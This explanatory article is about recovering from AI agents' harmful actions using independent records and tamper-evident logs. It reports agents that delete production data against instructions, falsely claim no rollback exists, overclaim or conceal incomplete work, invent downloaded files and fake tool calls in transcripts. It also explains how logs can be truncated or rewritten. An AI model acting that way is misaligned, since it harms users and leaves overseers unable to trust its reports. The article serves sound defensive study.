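# Recovering from an AI agent's actions without trusting its account of them

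## What must be recovered, and whose record says what happened

Recovery, in computing, means returning data and services to a correct state after something has damaged them. Engineers have done this for decades after disk failures, software faults and human mistakes, usually with someone available who could give a fair account of what went wrong. An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a database or an email service. When it finishes, it writes a report of what it did, but studies have found that these reports are often wrong. The people who repair an agent's damage therefore need other evidence, such as logs, stored copies of the data and records held by other parties.

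In the best-known case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted records from the live database during a code freeze, when it had been told to change nothing. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, and SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The app was a demo, but the data in it were real, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

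The agent's story changed as Lemkin questioned it. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) quotes an early version, in which the database "appears empty" and "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". In later messages quoted by heise online, the agent said it had run `npm run db:push` without permission, a command that typically alters a database's tables to match the app's code. The agent then claimed that no rollback was possible and that no version of the database survived. Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his 19 July post and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune describes the recovery as manual and heise online describes it as the import of a backup, but the agent's claim was false on all of these accounts.

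The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, had also publicly described how the platform saved the code and data of each version as a checkpoint. The platform had therefore made the copy that rescued Lemkin, without the agent's involvement. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The false claim about the rollback delayed the recovery, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, and the error persisted in published accounts after it was refuted. Hackaday told its readers that Replit had no rollback features, and a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident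 monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, refers to "permanent data loss".

The agent's confession also leaves unclear when the data was lost. The agent wrote that it ran the command because it "panicked" on seeing an apparently empty database, which would mean the database looked empty before the command that supposedly emptied it. An earlier query may have failed or searched the wrong place, or an earlier command may have done the damage. The published screenshots do not show which happened, since they consist largely of the agent's own messages, and The Stack notes that Lemkin did not post his precise prompts or the entire sequence of events. Lemkin could do without the answer because a usable copy existed and little else had changed in the meantime, conditions that will not always hold for others.

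### How an agent acts, and who writes each record

A language model produces text. To act on anything outside the conversation, it needs a harness, the software that runs the agent. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments. The harness (or, for some tools, the model provider's servers) then carries out the call, such as querying a database or passing a message to a mail service, and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call.

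The agent's closing message is its report. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gives a typical example: "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The message signals that the work is over and that control returns to the user. The loop, as Bolin describes it, has no step that compares this message with the earlier tool calls.

The harness usually keeps a log, called the run record. In Codex's conversation history, each tool call produces two entries with a shared identifier, one containing the tool's name and arguments and the other its output. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves every message, tool use and result to a plaintext file on the user's machine, according to *How Claude Code works*. It keeps these files for 30 days by default.

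The run record is much more reliable than the agent's report, because the harness writes it as things happen and the model does not choose what goes in. But it contains only requests and replies, and the change itself happens in an outside service. A run record of the Replit incident would contain the line `npm run db:push` and whatever text the command printed, but probably not the roughly 2,400 records that disappeared. If the database commits a change and the connection drops before the reply arrives, the harness logs an error, and the model may well conclude that nothing happened. Only the outside service can log what it actually did, and that log is an independent record if neither the agent nor the harness controls it.

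The agent's report is the least direct record of what happened. The model's only information about the outside world comes from tool results, and on a long run it may lose even those. Bolin explains that Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it grows past a set size, so an agent asked about its earlier work may be answering from a summary.

Occasionally the harness writes the report instead of the model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 25 of them, a content filter had cut off the model that coordinated the work, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues follow common usage in defining an agent as a model plus its harness. For recovery it is useful to distinguish the two, because a faulty model spoils the report, while a faulty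 harness can spoil the run record as well.

### An invented case and its three questions

This example is invented and kept small so that the arithmetic is easy. A company keeps its customer and order records in one database, and an employee gives an agent a routine task.

| Time | Event | In the agent's report? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | An employee asks the agent to merge duplicate customers | – |
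| 14:05 | The agent merges 40 duplicates | Yes |
| 14:07 | The agent wrongly deletes 300 other customers | No |
| 14:09 | The agent emails 25 customers | No |
| 14:07 to 15:30 | Other users place 180 orders | – |
| 15:30 | Someone notices that customers are missing | – |

Whoever takes charge at 15:30 first has to find out what happened. The staff know that customers are missing, and they have a report that lists 40 merges, but neither would prompt anyone to look for 25 emails. The answer has to come from a record of actions that covers the mail service as well as the database.

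A record of what happened is not enough to restore lost data. A log entry reading "deleted 300 customers" gives the number of customers deleted but not their names and addresses. To recover those, the staff need a copy of the data from before 14:07 or a log detailed enough to include the old values.

The next question, which is easy to confuse with the previous one, is what the state should be now. At 14:00 the database still had its duplicates and none of the 180 new orders. The correct state at 15:30 includes the 40 merges, the 300 customers and the 180 orders. The database was never in that state during the afternoon, so no backup contains it and somebody has to construct it. Even then, the 25 emails remain in other people's inboxes, and no change to the database can remove them.

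In the Replit incident, restoring the earlier state was more or less all Lemkin needed. Wang and colleagues used a language model, following a written protocol, to assess 95 failed agent runs. By its assessment, restoring the agent's own state (its plan, notes and conversation) to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. The study did not check the model's agreement with human judges. In 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a shared or outside system, so the results provide little evidence about cases such as deleted customer records or sent emails, where restoring the agent's own state would presumably do less.

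A rollback's recovery boundary is the set of things it restores. That set may include the agent's memory but not the database, or the reverse. In Replit's current product, a rollback restores the database only if the user selects it, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. Anyone planning a recovery needs to know what the rollback will restore before starting it.

Engineers judge a restore by two measures. The recovery point is how much recent work the restore loses, usually expressed as a length of time. The recovery time is how long the restore takes. If a company copies its database every midnight, loses the disk at noon, and needs two hours to load the copy, its recovery point is twelve hours and its recovery time is two hours. Organisations commonly set targets for both and buy the equipment needed to meet them.

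An agent's silent mistake changes this calculation because the loss also depends on how long the mistake goes unnoticed. When a disk fails, people notice at once, and the loss depends on how recent the last copy is. In the invented case, even if the company had a perfect copy from the instant before 14:07, restoring the whole database to it would discard 83 minutes of other people's work, including all 180 orders. Each further minute before discovery adds about two more lost orders. A report that mentions only successes makes the delay longer. Even after discovery, a false claim that no rollback exists may keep people from starting one.

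### Three grades of distrust

How much machinery all this requires depends on what the designer is prepared to assume about the agent.

The mildest assumption is that the agent is honestly mistaken, and its report is wrong because its information was wrong or missing. Masad's explanation of the rollback claim fits this assumption, as does another incident from the same month, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user named Anurag Gupta. The engineer Jack Vanlightly discusses that incident alongside Lemkin's, and the AI Incident Database attributes it to a misinterpreted sequence of commands. Guarding against honest mistakes requires a run record that people can read, a habit of checking the agent's report against the data, and recovery instructions that people can find without asking the agent. Giving the agent better information is also a remedy, and Replit later gave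 its agent access to the documentation.

An agent can also misreport without tampering. The logs and backups stay intact, but the agent's messages contradict results it has already received or describe work that never took place. According to The Register, Lemkin complained before the deletion that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and had misstated the outcome of a software test. More documentation would not help much. Designers have to keep the agent's report out of every recovery decision and be wary of other things the agent makes. Lemkin's agent, for example, also created a database of 4,000 fictional people, which would have passed a check that only counted rows.

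The harshest assumption is that the agent or its harness can alter the logs and backups. File permissions often allow this. Claude Code's session file sits in the user's home directory, and a shell command running under that user's account can ordinarily edit it unless a sandbox (a restriction on what a program may touch) prevents this. Codex's sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex supplies, but tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits, as Bolin notes. In the invented case, if someone removed the entries for 14:07 and 14:09, the run record would match the report perfectly, but the match would be worthless as evidence. A design for this grade needs stored copies that the agent's credentials cannot delete, a log that makes later edits detectable, and an independent record of actions the harness never logged.

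The grade that a design must meet depends at least as much on what the agent's credentials can reach as on any theory of why its reports go wrong. The harshest grade takes substantial resources to meet, and the Replit incident is not an example of it, since none of the accounts describes the agent altering a log or a backup. The agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but this was false because the platform kept the checkpoints where the agent could not reach them. If they had been in a folder that the agent could empty, a careless clean-up command would have made the claim true, even with no intent to conceal anything.

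Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement about the deleted database. But challenging an agent produces another report, which may be more or less accurate than the last. SaaStr drew a better lesson when it asked for backup and recovery procedures that people verify independently and that don't rely on the AI's knowledge. Lemkin tried the rollback in July 2025, and that settled whether the database could be restored.

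## How accurate agents' reports of their own work are

Anyone with a full record of an agent's run can check the agent's report against it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,140 runs by twelve models, using a test called OverclaimBench. The test has five reviewing tasks: auditing the security of a billing service, checking a set of infrastructure settings, deciding whether payments software is ready for release, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next stretch of work from 519 documents. The prompts are neutral and ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

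The tasks are long, but all the files for any one task fit within the context window (the text a model can take in at once) of each of the eight proprietary models, so those models did not need to skip any. The proprietary models ran in their makers' coding programs, such as Claude Code and Codex. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, all ran in Claude Code.

The researchers determined which files an agent had looked at by searching the output of its tool calls for lines of text that occur in only one file. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared. Calls by subagents (agents that the main agent gives part of the work) also counted, but seeing a file's name did not. This test is generous, since an agent could pass it by reading a single unique line of every file.

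Agents still left the review incomplete in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read what each of those agents had delivered, along with the list of untouched files. It judged that 409 agents falsely claimed a complete review, 213 didn't mention the gap and 152 admitted it. Smyth and colleagues count both of the first two groups as misleading, which makes 622 of the 774 incomplete runs, or 80.4%.

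| Model | Runs | Incomplete | False claim of full review | Gap unmentioned | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 42 | 5 | 82.5% |
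| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 42 | 15 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 82 | 28 | 46 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 78 | 44 | 31 | 96.2% |

Gemini has only 40 runs because it refused the three tasks that involve code. The models also differ in how they mislead. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but wrote that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 candidly told the user that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and it named the largest group of unread proofs as the main gap.

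The researchers had also planted between one and four serious defects in each task's files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned their readers, who would otherwise have had no reason to look again. Agents missed defects mainly because they skipped some of the reading. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not.

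These rates describe long, tedious reviews and probably overstate the problem for agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they refined the tasks mostly against Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. OverclaimBench also measures claims about work that an agent did not do, while people repairing a database worry at least as much about work that an agent did but left out of its report.

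### When the task cannot be done as asked

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing document. An honest agent would report the obstacle or say where its answer came from. When the tool for reading files was broken, the agents gave an answer without disclosing either in an average of 62.5% of tasks, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. In another group of tasks, the requested file was unreadable, but a file with a similar name was in the same folder. The agents used the substitute without saying so in 53.6% of cases.

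When asked to download a document that did not exist, the agents in 45% of cases invented its contents, saved them on the user's disk and passed the file off as the download. This result matters most for recovery, because anyone who later opened the folder would find a plausible file with no hint of its origin. GPT-5 never passed off an invented file as the download, because it consistently labelled the files it made up as synthetic. But in 62.5% of tasks it hid the fact that the file reader was broken, so its honesty about invented files did not carry over to the broken reader.

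Guo and colleagues then instructed three of the models with the highest concealment rates not to guess and to report anything abnormal. The rate fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for a DeepSeek model, from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5 and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2. Removing the requirement for a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice, lowered it by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Both changes are easy to make, and a form for an agent's results should include a place for failures. But even a 25% concealment rate is far too high to base a repair on the agent's report.

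All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and the obstacles were deliberate. Records of ordinary use might be more representative.

### What ordinary coding sessions show

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 coding sessions from ordinary use. The study used a language model, GPT-5.4, to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass threw out almost half of the candidates for lack of evidence and left 16,118 episodes. In 22.58% of these, or about 3,640, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, usually by announcing success too early. The percentage is a share of episodes, not sessions, and a session can contain several episodes. An episode can also involve several kinds of failure.

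The study did not count the accurate reports in those sessions, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a report is wrong. It also covers only failures that a developer noticed and complained about in the conversation. In the invented case, the deletion of 300 customers would have been missing from such data at 14:10, when the agent had finished and the employee had no reason to complain.

Most episodes in the study have no visible resolution. Among the 1,504 that do, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3%, and in 91% the correction came only after the developer objected. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, but Tang and colleagues attribute the mild outcomes partly to developers who were watching and stepped in, which can't happen when an agent runs unattended.

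### The developers' own figures

AI companies publish test results in system cards, which accompany the release of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test of whether a model honestly summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

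Fable 5 misleads in 4.6% of cases on Anthropic's test and in 75.5% of incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. The most likely explanation is that the tests demand different things. In Anthropic's test, the failures are in the material the model has to summarise. In an incomplete review, no error message shows that 59 files remain unopened, so the agent has to keep track of what it has not done. The wrong deletion in the invented case resembles the incomplete review because the database would have returned no error, so the agent would have seen no failure to report.

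Anthropic's daily use of Mythos 5 fits this reading. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes the company's study of 886 internal sessions. Recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

### Error, omission and intent

An agent's report can be false, as when an agent claims to have read 240 proofs after opening one. It can also be true but omit something important, as when an agent merges 40 customer records, deletes 300 others and reports only the merges. Comparing the report with the run record can reveal either problem, but it cannot show that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

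Guo and colleagues define deception without reference to intent. They score what the agent's actions achieved and what its report conveys, each as 1 for success or 0 for failure, and count it as deception whenever the report scores higher than the actions. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same inequality in *MCAIR* but call the result "unfaithfulness", arguing that nobody can infer intent from a record of actions alone.

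The records can sometimes show what information the agent had. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, the agent's search for a drug dose printed "Dose found: None", and the agent then stated a specific dose. Missing information doesn't excuse this, because the output showed that the search had found nothing, but the agent might have learned in training to always give an answer. Other false reports look more like ordinary error. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a proof with one faulty step, and in some runs the model restated the step correctly and then certified that it had checked the proof line by line. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it from memory.

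Training may encourage both habits. If graders see only a convincing summary, they will reward work that looks finished, and an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that hides it. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI explained false claims by its earlier model o3 in a similar way, but they did not test whether this explanation accounts for their own results.

Some misreporting appears to be more deliberate. In one incident, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated. According to Smyth and colleagues' summary of its findings, agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tried out ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. For recovery, the agents' motive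 matters less than the fact that they were falsifying the record an investigator would use to check their reports.

### Why a confession is also a report

After an incident, people often ask the agent to explain itself, and the answer can be very frank. Lemkin's agent said it had panicked, and an agent at the software company PocketOS also wrote a confession. Admissions are persuasive because a person who admits fault usually faces consequences. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, so this reason for believing an admission doesn't apply to it.

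An agent writes a confession the way it writes any other message, by continuing the conversation so far. By then the conversation includes the user's accusation, and models tend to echo views the user has expressed, which is known as sycophancy. The agent has no memory of the event beyond that conversation or, after a long run, a summary of it.

A confession is still useful if it mentions a command, a table or a time, because an investigator can look for that item in the run record or the database's own log. A statement like "I panicked" gives the investigator nothing to look up. The investigator should also search for actions the confession leaves out, since an agent can admit one mistake and omit another.

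### Monitors that flag doubtful reports

Xu and colleagues built a monitor that estimates, while an agent is still working, whether its final report will overstate what it achieved. At each step, the monitor takes the numbers the model computes internally and combines them with those from the first step, when the model reads the request, and a weighted average of those from the previous two or three steps. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, converts the combination into a probability. The researchers developed the monitor on 3,210 labelled runs by three small open models.

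The monitor assigned a higher risk to an unfaithful run than to a faithful one in 91% to 93% of comparisons. Language models that judged the same runs from the outside did so at most 84% of the time, even with the full record of actions. When the estimated risk passes 50%, the harness instructs the agent to review its history and correct any claim that the evidence does not support. When the prompt urged the agent not to give up, this step cut the rate of unfaithful reports from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma3-12B and from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B. Across all the prompts tried on these two models, the rate fell by an average of about 41 percentage points.

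Asking an agent to look again can therefore improve its report considerably, at least when the request directs it to the evidence. But 9.8% of reports remained unfaithful even in the best case, which combined the monitor with a prompt asking for honesty. The monitor also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have. And a database administrator who is warned that a report is doubtful still has to find out which 300 rows are missing.

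### Will better models make the problem go away?

Some of the evidence suggests that agents' reports might become more accurate. The rate on Anthropic's test fell from 65.2% to under 5%, and Tang and colleagues found that episodes of any kind became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents that finish more of their work also have less to conceal. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade subagents. Requiring them cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and misleading ones from 276 to 183.

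Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and more capable models did no better on this measure in either the Claude or the GPT family. After o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, but 93.6% of the incomplete reviews from the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading. In Tang and colleagues' data, the share of episodes that involved a false self-report grew while the total number of episodes fell, so the number of false self-reports may have risen or fallen.

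Newer releases have not steadily improved. Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 5 above Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but on OverclaimBench, Sonnet 5 falsely claimed to have done a full review more often than any other model that had 100 runs. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. It also assessed Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models".

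Neither OverclaimBench nor the June system card covers Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that testers found the new models communicate more clearly, which doesn't show that their reports are more accurate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding from one research exercise that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty".

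Test scores for such models are also becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts (reported in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. It is unknown how this affects the accuracy of reports in real use.

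Even if the improvement continues, some reports will still be wrong. At a rate of 3.7%, a company with 1,000 failed sessions would receive about 37 dishonest summaries and couldn't reliably identify them from the text. Even a perfectly honest agent would sometimes be wrong, for instance when a dropped connection hides a change that the database has already made.

### Are reports good enough to start an investigation?

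Agents' reports of their own work are often accurate. In OverclaimBench, 518 of the 1,140 reports were not misleading, and many of the misleading ones contained real findings. In one report, Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 files of a payments program when it had opened 175, but it still found three of the four planted defects. An investigator who ignored that report would have lost those findings.

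Using the report to decide when to stop is dangerous. OverclaimBench contains 409 false claims of a full review and at most 366 true ones, so a reader who believed every such claim would have been wrong more than half the time.

In the invented case, the staff can treat the agent's 15:30 report as a list of claims to check. They look for the 40 merges in the run record and find them at 14:05. They then search the record for tool calls missing from the report and find the deletion at 14:07 and the emails at 14:09. Checking only the report's claims would have missed both. The method depends on the run record still holding those two entries as the harness wrote them, and readers are poor at noticing when someone has altered a log.

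## Append-only logs that reveal tampering

An ordinary log is a text file, and anyone who can add a line to it can usually delete one too. Cryptography can make the deletion detectable in a later check, but cannot prevent it. Engineers call a log with this property tamper-evident. It protects integrity, meaning that recorded entries have not changed since the harness wrote them.

The technique predates AI agents by decades. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) modeled it on the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages leave a visible trace if a scientist removes or inserts one. Digital files have no binding, so the paper mathematically links each record to the one before it, a method that logs for agents still use.

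### What an entry must contain

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever the harness wrote, including its errors, so designers have to settle the contents first. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, give each action eight fields. For the deletion at 14:07 in the invented case, they might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Entry for 14:07 |
|---|---|---|
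| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Delete customers, with 300 customer numbers |
| Policy | The automatic rules that checked the action, and their verdict | Allowed |
| Approval | Who approved it, when, and what they saw | Nobody |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The full database command |
| Effects | The reply, the change in the data, or the error | 300 rows deleted, with their old contents |
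| Context | The sources the agent used, and whether the system was live or a test | Live customer database |
| Code | Fingerprints of the agent's and tools' software | Version in use that day |
| Delegation | Any other agent that requested the action | None |

Each record also carries a sequence number, a time and the identity of the recorder. Intent and execution have separate fields, so a reader can see whether the command that ran differs from the one the model proposed. The design leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it. The effects field is probably the most valuable for recovery, provided it includes the old contents of the rows.

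A log can fail to record a command's exact arguments. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a tool that checks an agent's actions against a policy and logs each decision. It has separate adapters for Claude Code and Codex, which translate their actions into a common format. Zhou found that the Codex adapter joined a command's arguments with spaces, so a command with the single argument "a b" and one with the two arguments "a" and "b" produced identical entries, although they print different things. With a delete command, the log might not show whether the agent removed one folder named "old data" or two named "old" and "data". Zhou used artificial inputs and did not show that Codex sends such commands in practice, but if it did, no cryptography applied later could recover the difference.

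CATP writes a log entry to disk before it allows an action, and it blocks the action if the write fails. After a crash, the log may list an action that never ran, but this is easier to deal with than an action that ran and left no entry. An entry written in advance cannot include the result, so CATP normally adds another entry afterwards. In one of Zhou's tests, however, Codex edited a file without signalling that it had finished, so the log showed only that the edit had been allowed.

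### Chaining the entries

The link between entries relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one. Reordering an entry's fields would change its fingerprint, so the software must first put every entry into one standard form. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format with a fixed field order.

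In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and hᵢ is the resulting fingerprint. The starting value h₀ is arbitrary, often a row of zeros.

Real fingerprints are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number of records in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 0.

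| Entry | Calculation | Stored fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05, merge 40 | 31 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 040 |
| 14:07, delete 300 | 31 × 40 + 300 = 1,540 | 540 |
| 14:09, email 25 | 31 × 540 + 25 = 16,765 | 765 |

Suppose someone later changes 300 to 3 in the 14:07 entry. A checker who recomputes that entry's fingerprint gets 31 × 40 + 3 = 1,243, whose last three digits, 243, do not match the stored 540. If the forger also replaces 540 with 243, the mismatch moves to the 14:09 entry, where the checker gets 31 × 243 + 25 = 7,558, or 558, instead of the stored 765. Deleting the 14:07 entry also causes a mismatch at 14:09, because the checker gets 31 × 40 + 25 = 1,265, or 265.

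In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a small open-source library that chains log entries with SHA-256. Nakrani built 2,000 logs and tampered with each one by editing a field, swapping two events, deleting an event or inserting a forged one, using each method on 500 logs. Verification detected the tampering every time. This follows from how the chain works, so the trials mainly test the code. Recording an event took 22.4 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for adding it to an unprotected list in memory. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

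### Rewriting the chain or cutting its end

The forger in the toy example could have made every link in the chain correct by also replacing 765 with 558. Computing SHA-256 requires no secret, so anyone who controls the storage can change an entry and recompute everything after it, as Nakrani acknowledges. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a similar log for AI agents that design genomes, concludes that the chain detects accidental corruption and tampering by ordinary users but not a rewrite by someone with administrative control. An agent with shell access may have administrative control.

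Deleting entries from the end of the log is even simpler. Without the 14:09 entry, the toy chain ends at 540 and passes every check, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The log then looks like it came from a shorter run. Nakrani's check caught all 500 deletions, but as described it would accept a log missing only its last event, so the trials presumably never deleted that event.

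A secret key makes the log harder to rewrite. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) computes each link with HMAC, a standard way of mixing a key into a hash, so a forger without the key cannot produce valid fingerprints. But the harness needs the key to write the next entry, and an intruder on the same machine can often find it. Even without the key, an intruder can delete entries from the end of the log, because doing so requires no new fingerprints.

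*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) addresses the problem of a stolen key by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine shares its first key with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry, it hashes the current key to get the next one and permanently erases the old one. The hash can't be reversed, so an intruder who arrives after entry 50 finds the key for entry 51 but can't work out the earlier ones. The trusted machine can derive every key from the first, so it will detect any change to the first 50 entries when it checks the log. It can also detect that entries are missing from the end, because a complete log finishes with a closing message and the intruder doesn't have the key needed to forge one at an earlier point.

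Schneier and Kelsey note that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken control of the logging machine, because from then on it will log whatever the attacker wants. If an intruder had taken over the machine at 14:08 in the invented case, the staff could still trust the entries for 14:05 and 14:07 but would have no reason to believe the one for 14:09.

If an agent controlled the logging machine from its first action, none of the log entries would be trustworthy. The logging software therefore has to run somewhere the agent's tools cannot reach. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), for example, places it on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials.

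### Merkle trees and short proofs

To check one entry in a hash chain, a reader has to recompute every link between that entry and a fingerprint the reader already trusts. A company can easily do this with its own log, but an outsider, such as a customer's auditor, has to obtain a large part of the log to confirm a single entry.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint, the root, remains. Suppose a log has four entries and the company wants to prove that entry 3 is among them. It gives the auditor entry 3, the fingerprint of entry 4, and the combined fingerprint of entries 1 and 2. The auditor computes a root from these and checks that it matches the log's root. This inclusion proof works without showing the auditor the other three entries.

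Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A log of 100,000 entries needs 17 fingerprints, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. With SHA-256, those take up 544 bytes. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta brought these shorter proofs to time-stamping in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992). They compared the tree to a tournament in which each player has to remember only a short list of opponents. Crosby and Wallach built a log of 80 million events for *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They could prove that any event was in it with about 3 KB of data, and estimated that a hash chain might need 800 MB.

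Crosby and Wallach's tree can also show that today's log extends last week's without altering it. An auditor who kept last week's root asks for a small set of fingerprints, computes both roots from them, and checks that one matches the root they kept and the other matches today's. Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on the same kind of proof. The record covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the idea to agents' actions.

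Whoever controls the storage can rebuild a hash tree as easily as a hash chain, so the proofs are useful only if outsiders keep old roots and ask for proofs against them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a certain root can tamper freely with the entries under it.

An operator can also keep two versions of one log. Suppose the company shows its staff a log with all three entries and an auditor a log that omits the deletion, each with its own correctly computed chain and root. Both logs pass every check, and only comparing the two roots reveals the deception.

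### Anchoring the log with an outside party

A rewritten log, a shortened log and a divergent copy all end in a different fingerprint from the genuine log. An anchor is a copy of the genuine fingerprint, usually with the number of entries, that an outside party keeps. In the toy example, an outsider who holds "three entries, 765" can reject the rewritten log because it ends in 558, and the shortened log because it has only two entries.

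An anchor covers only the entries that existed when somebody made it. Zhou demonstrated this with a log of 600 entries and anchors at entries 200 and 400:

| Log shown to the checker | Check of the chain alone | Check against the anchor at 400 |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 entries | Passes | Passes |
| First 550 entries | Passes | Passes |
| First 350 entries | Passes | Fails |
| All 600, with entry 100 altered | Fails | Fails |

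In this test, the anchor covered the first 400 of the log's 600 entries, so a forger could have removed up to 200 entries from the end without being detected. Cutting the log to 550 entries, for example, removes the last 50 actions but leaves every anchored entry in place. Cutting it to 350 is detectable because the log is then too short to contain all 400 anchored entries.

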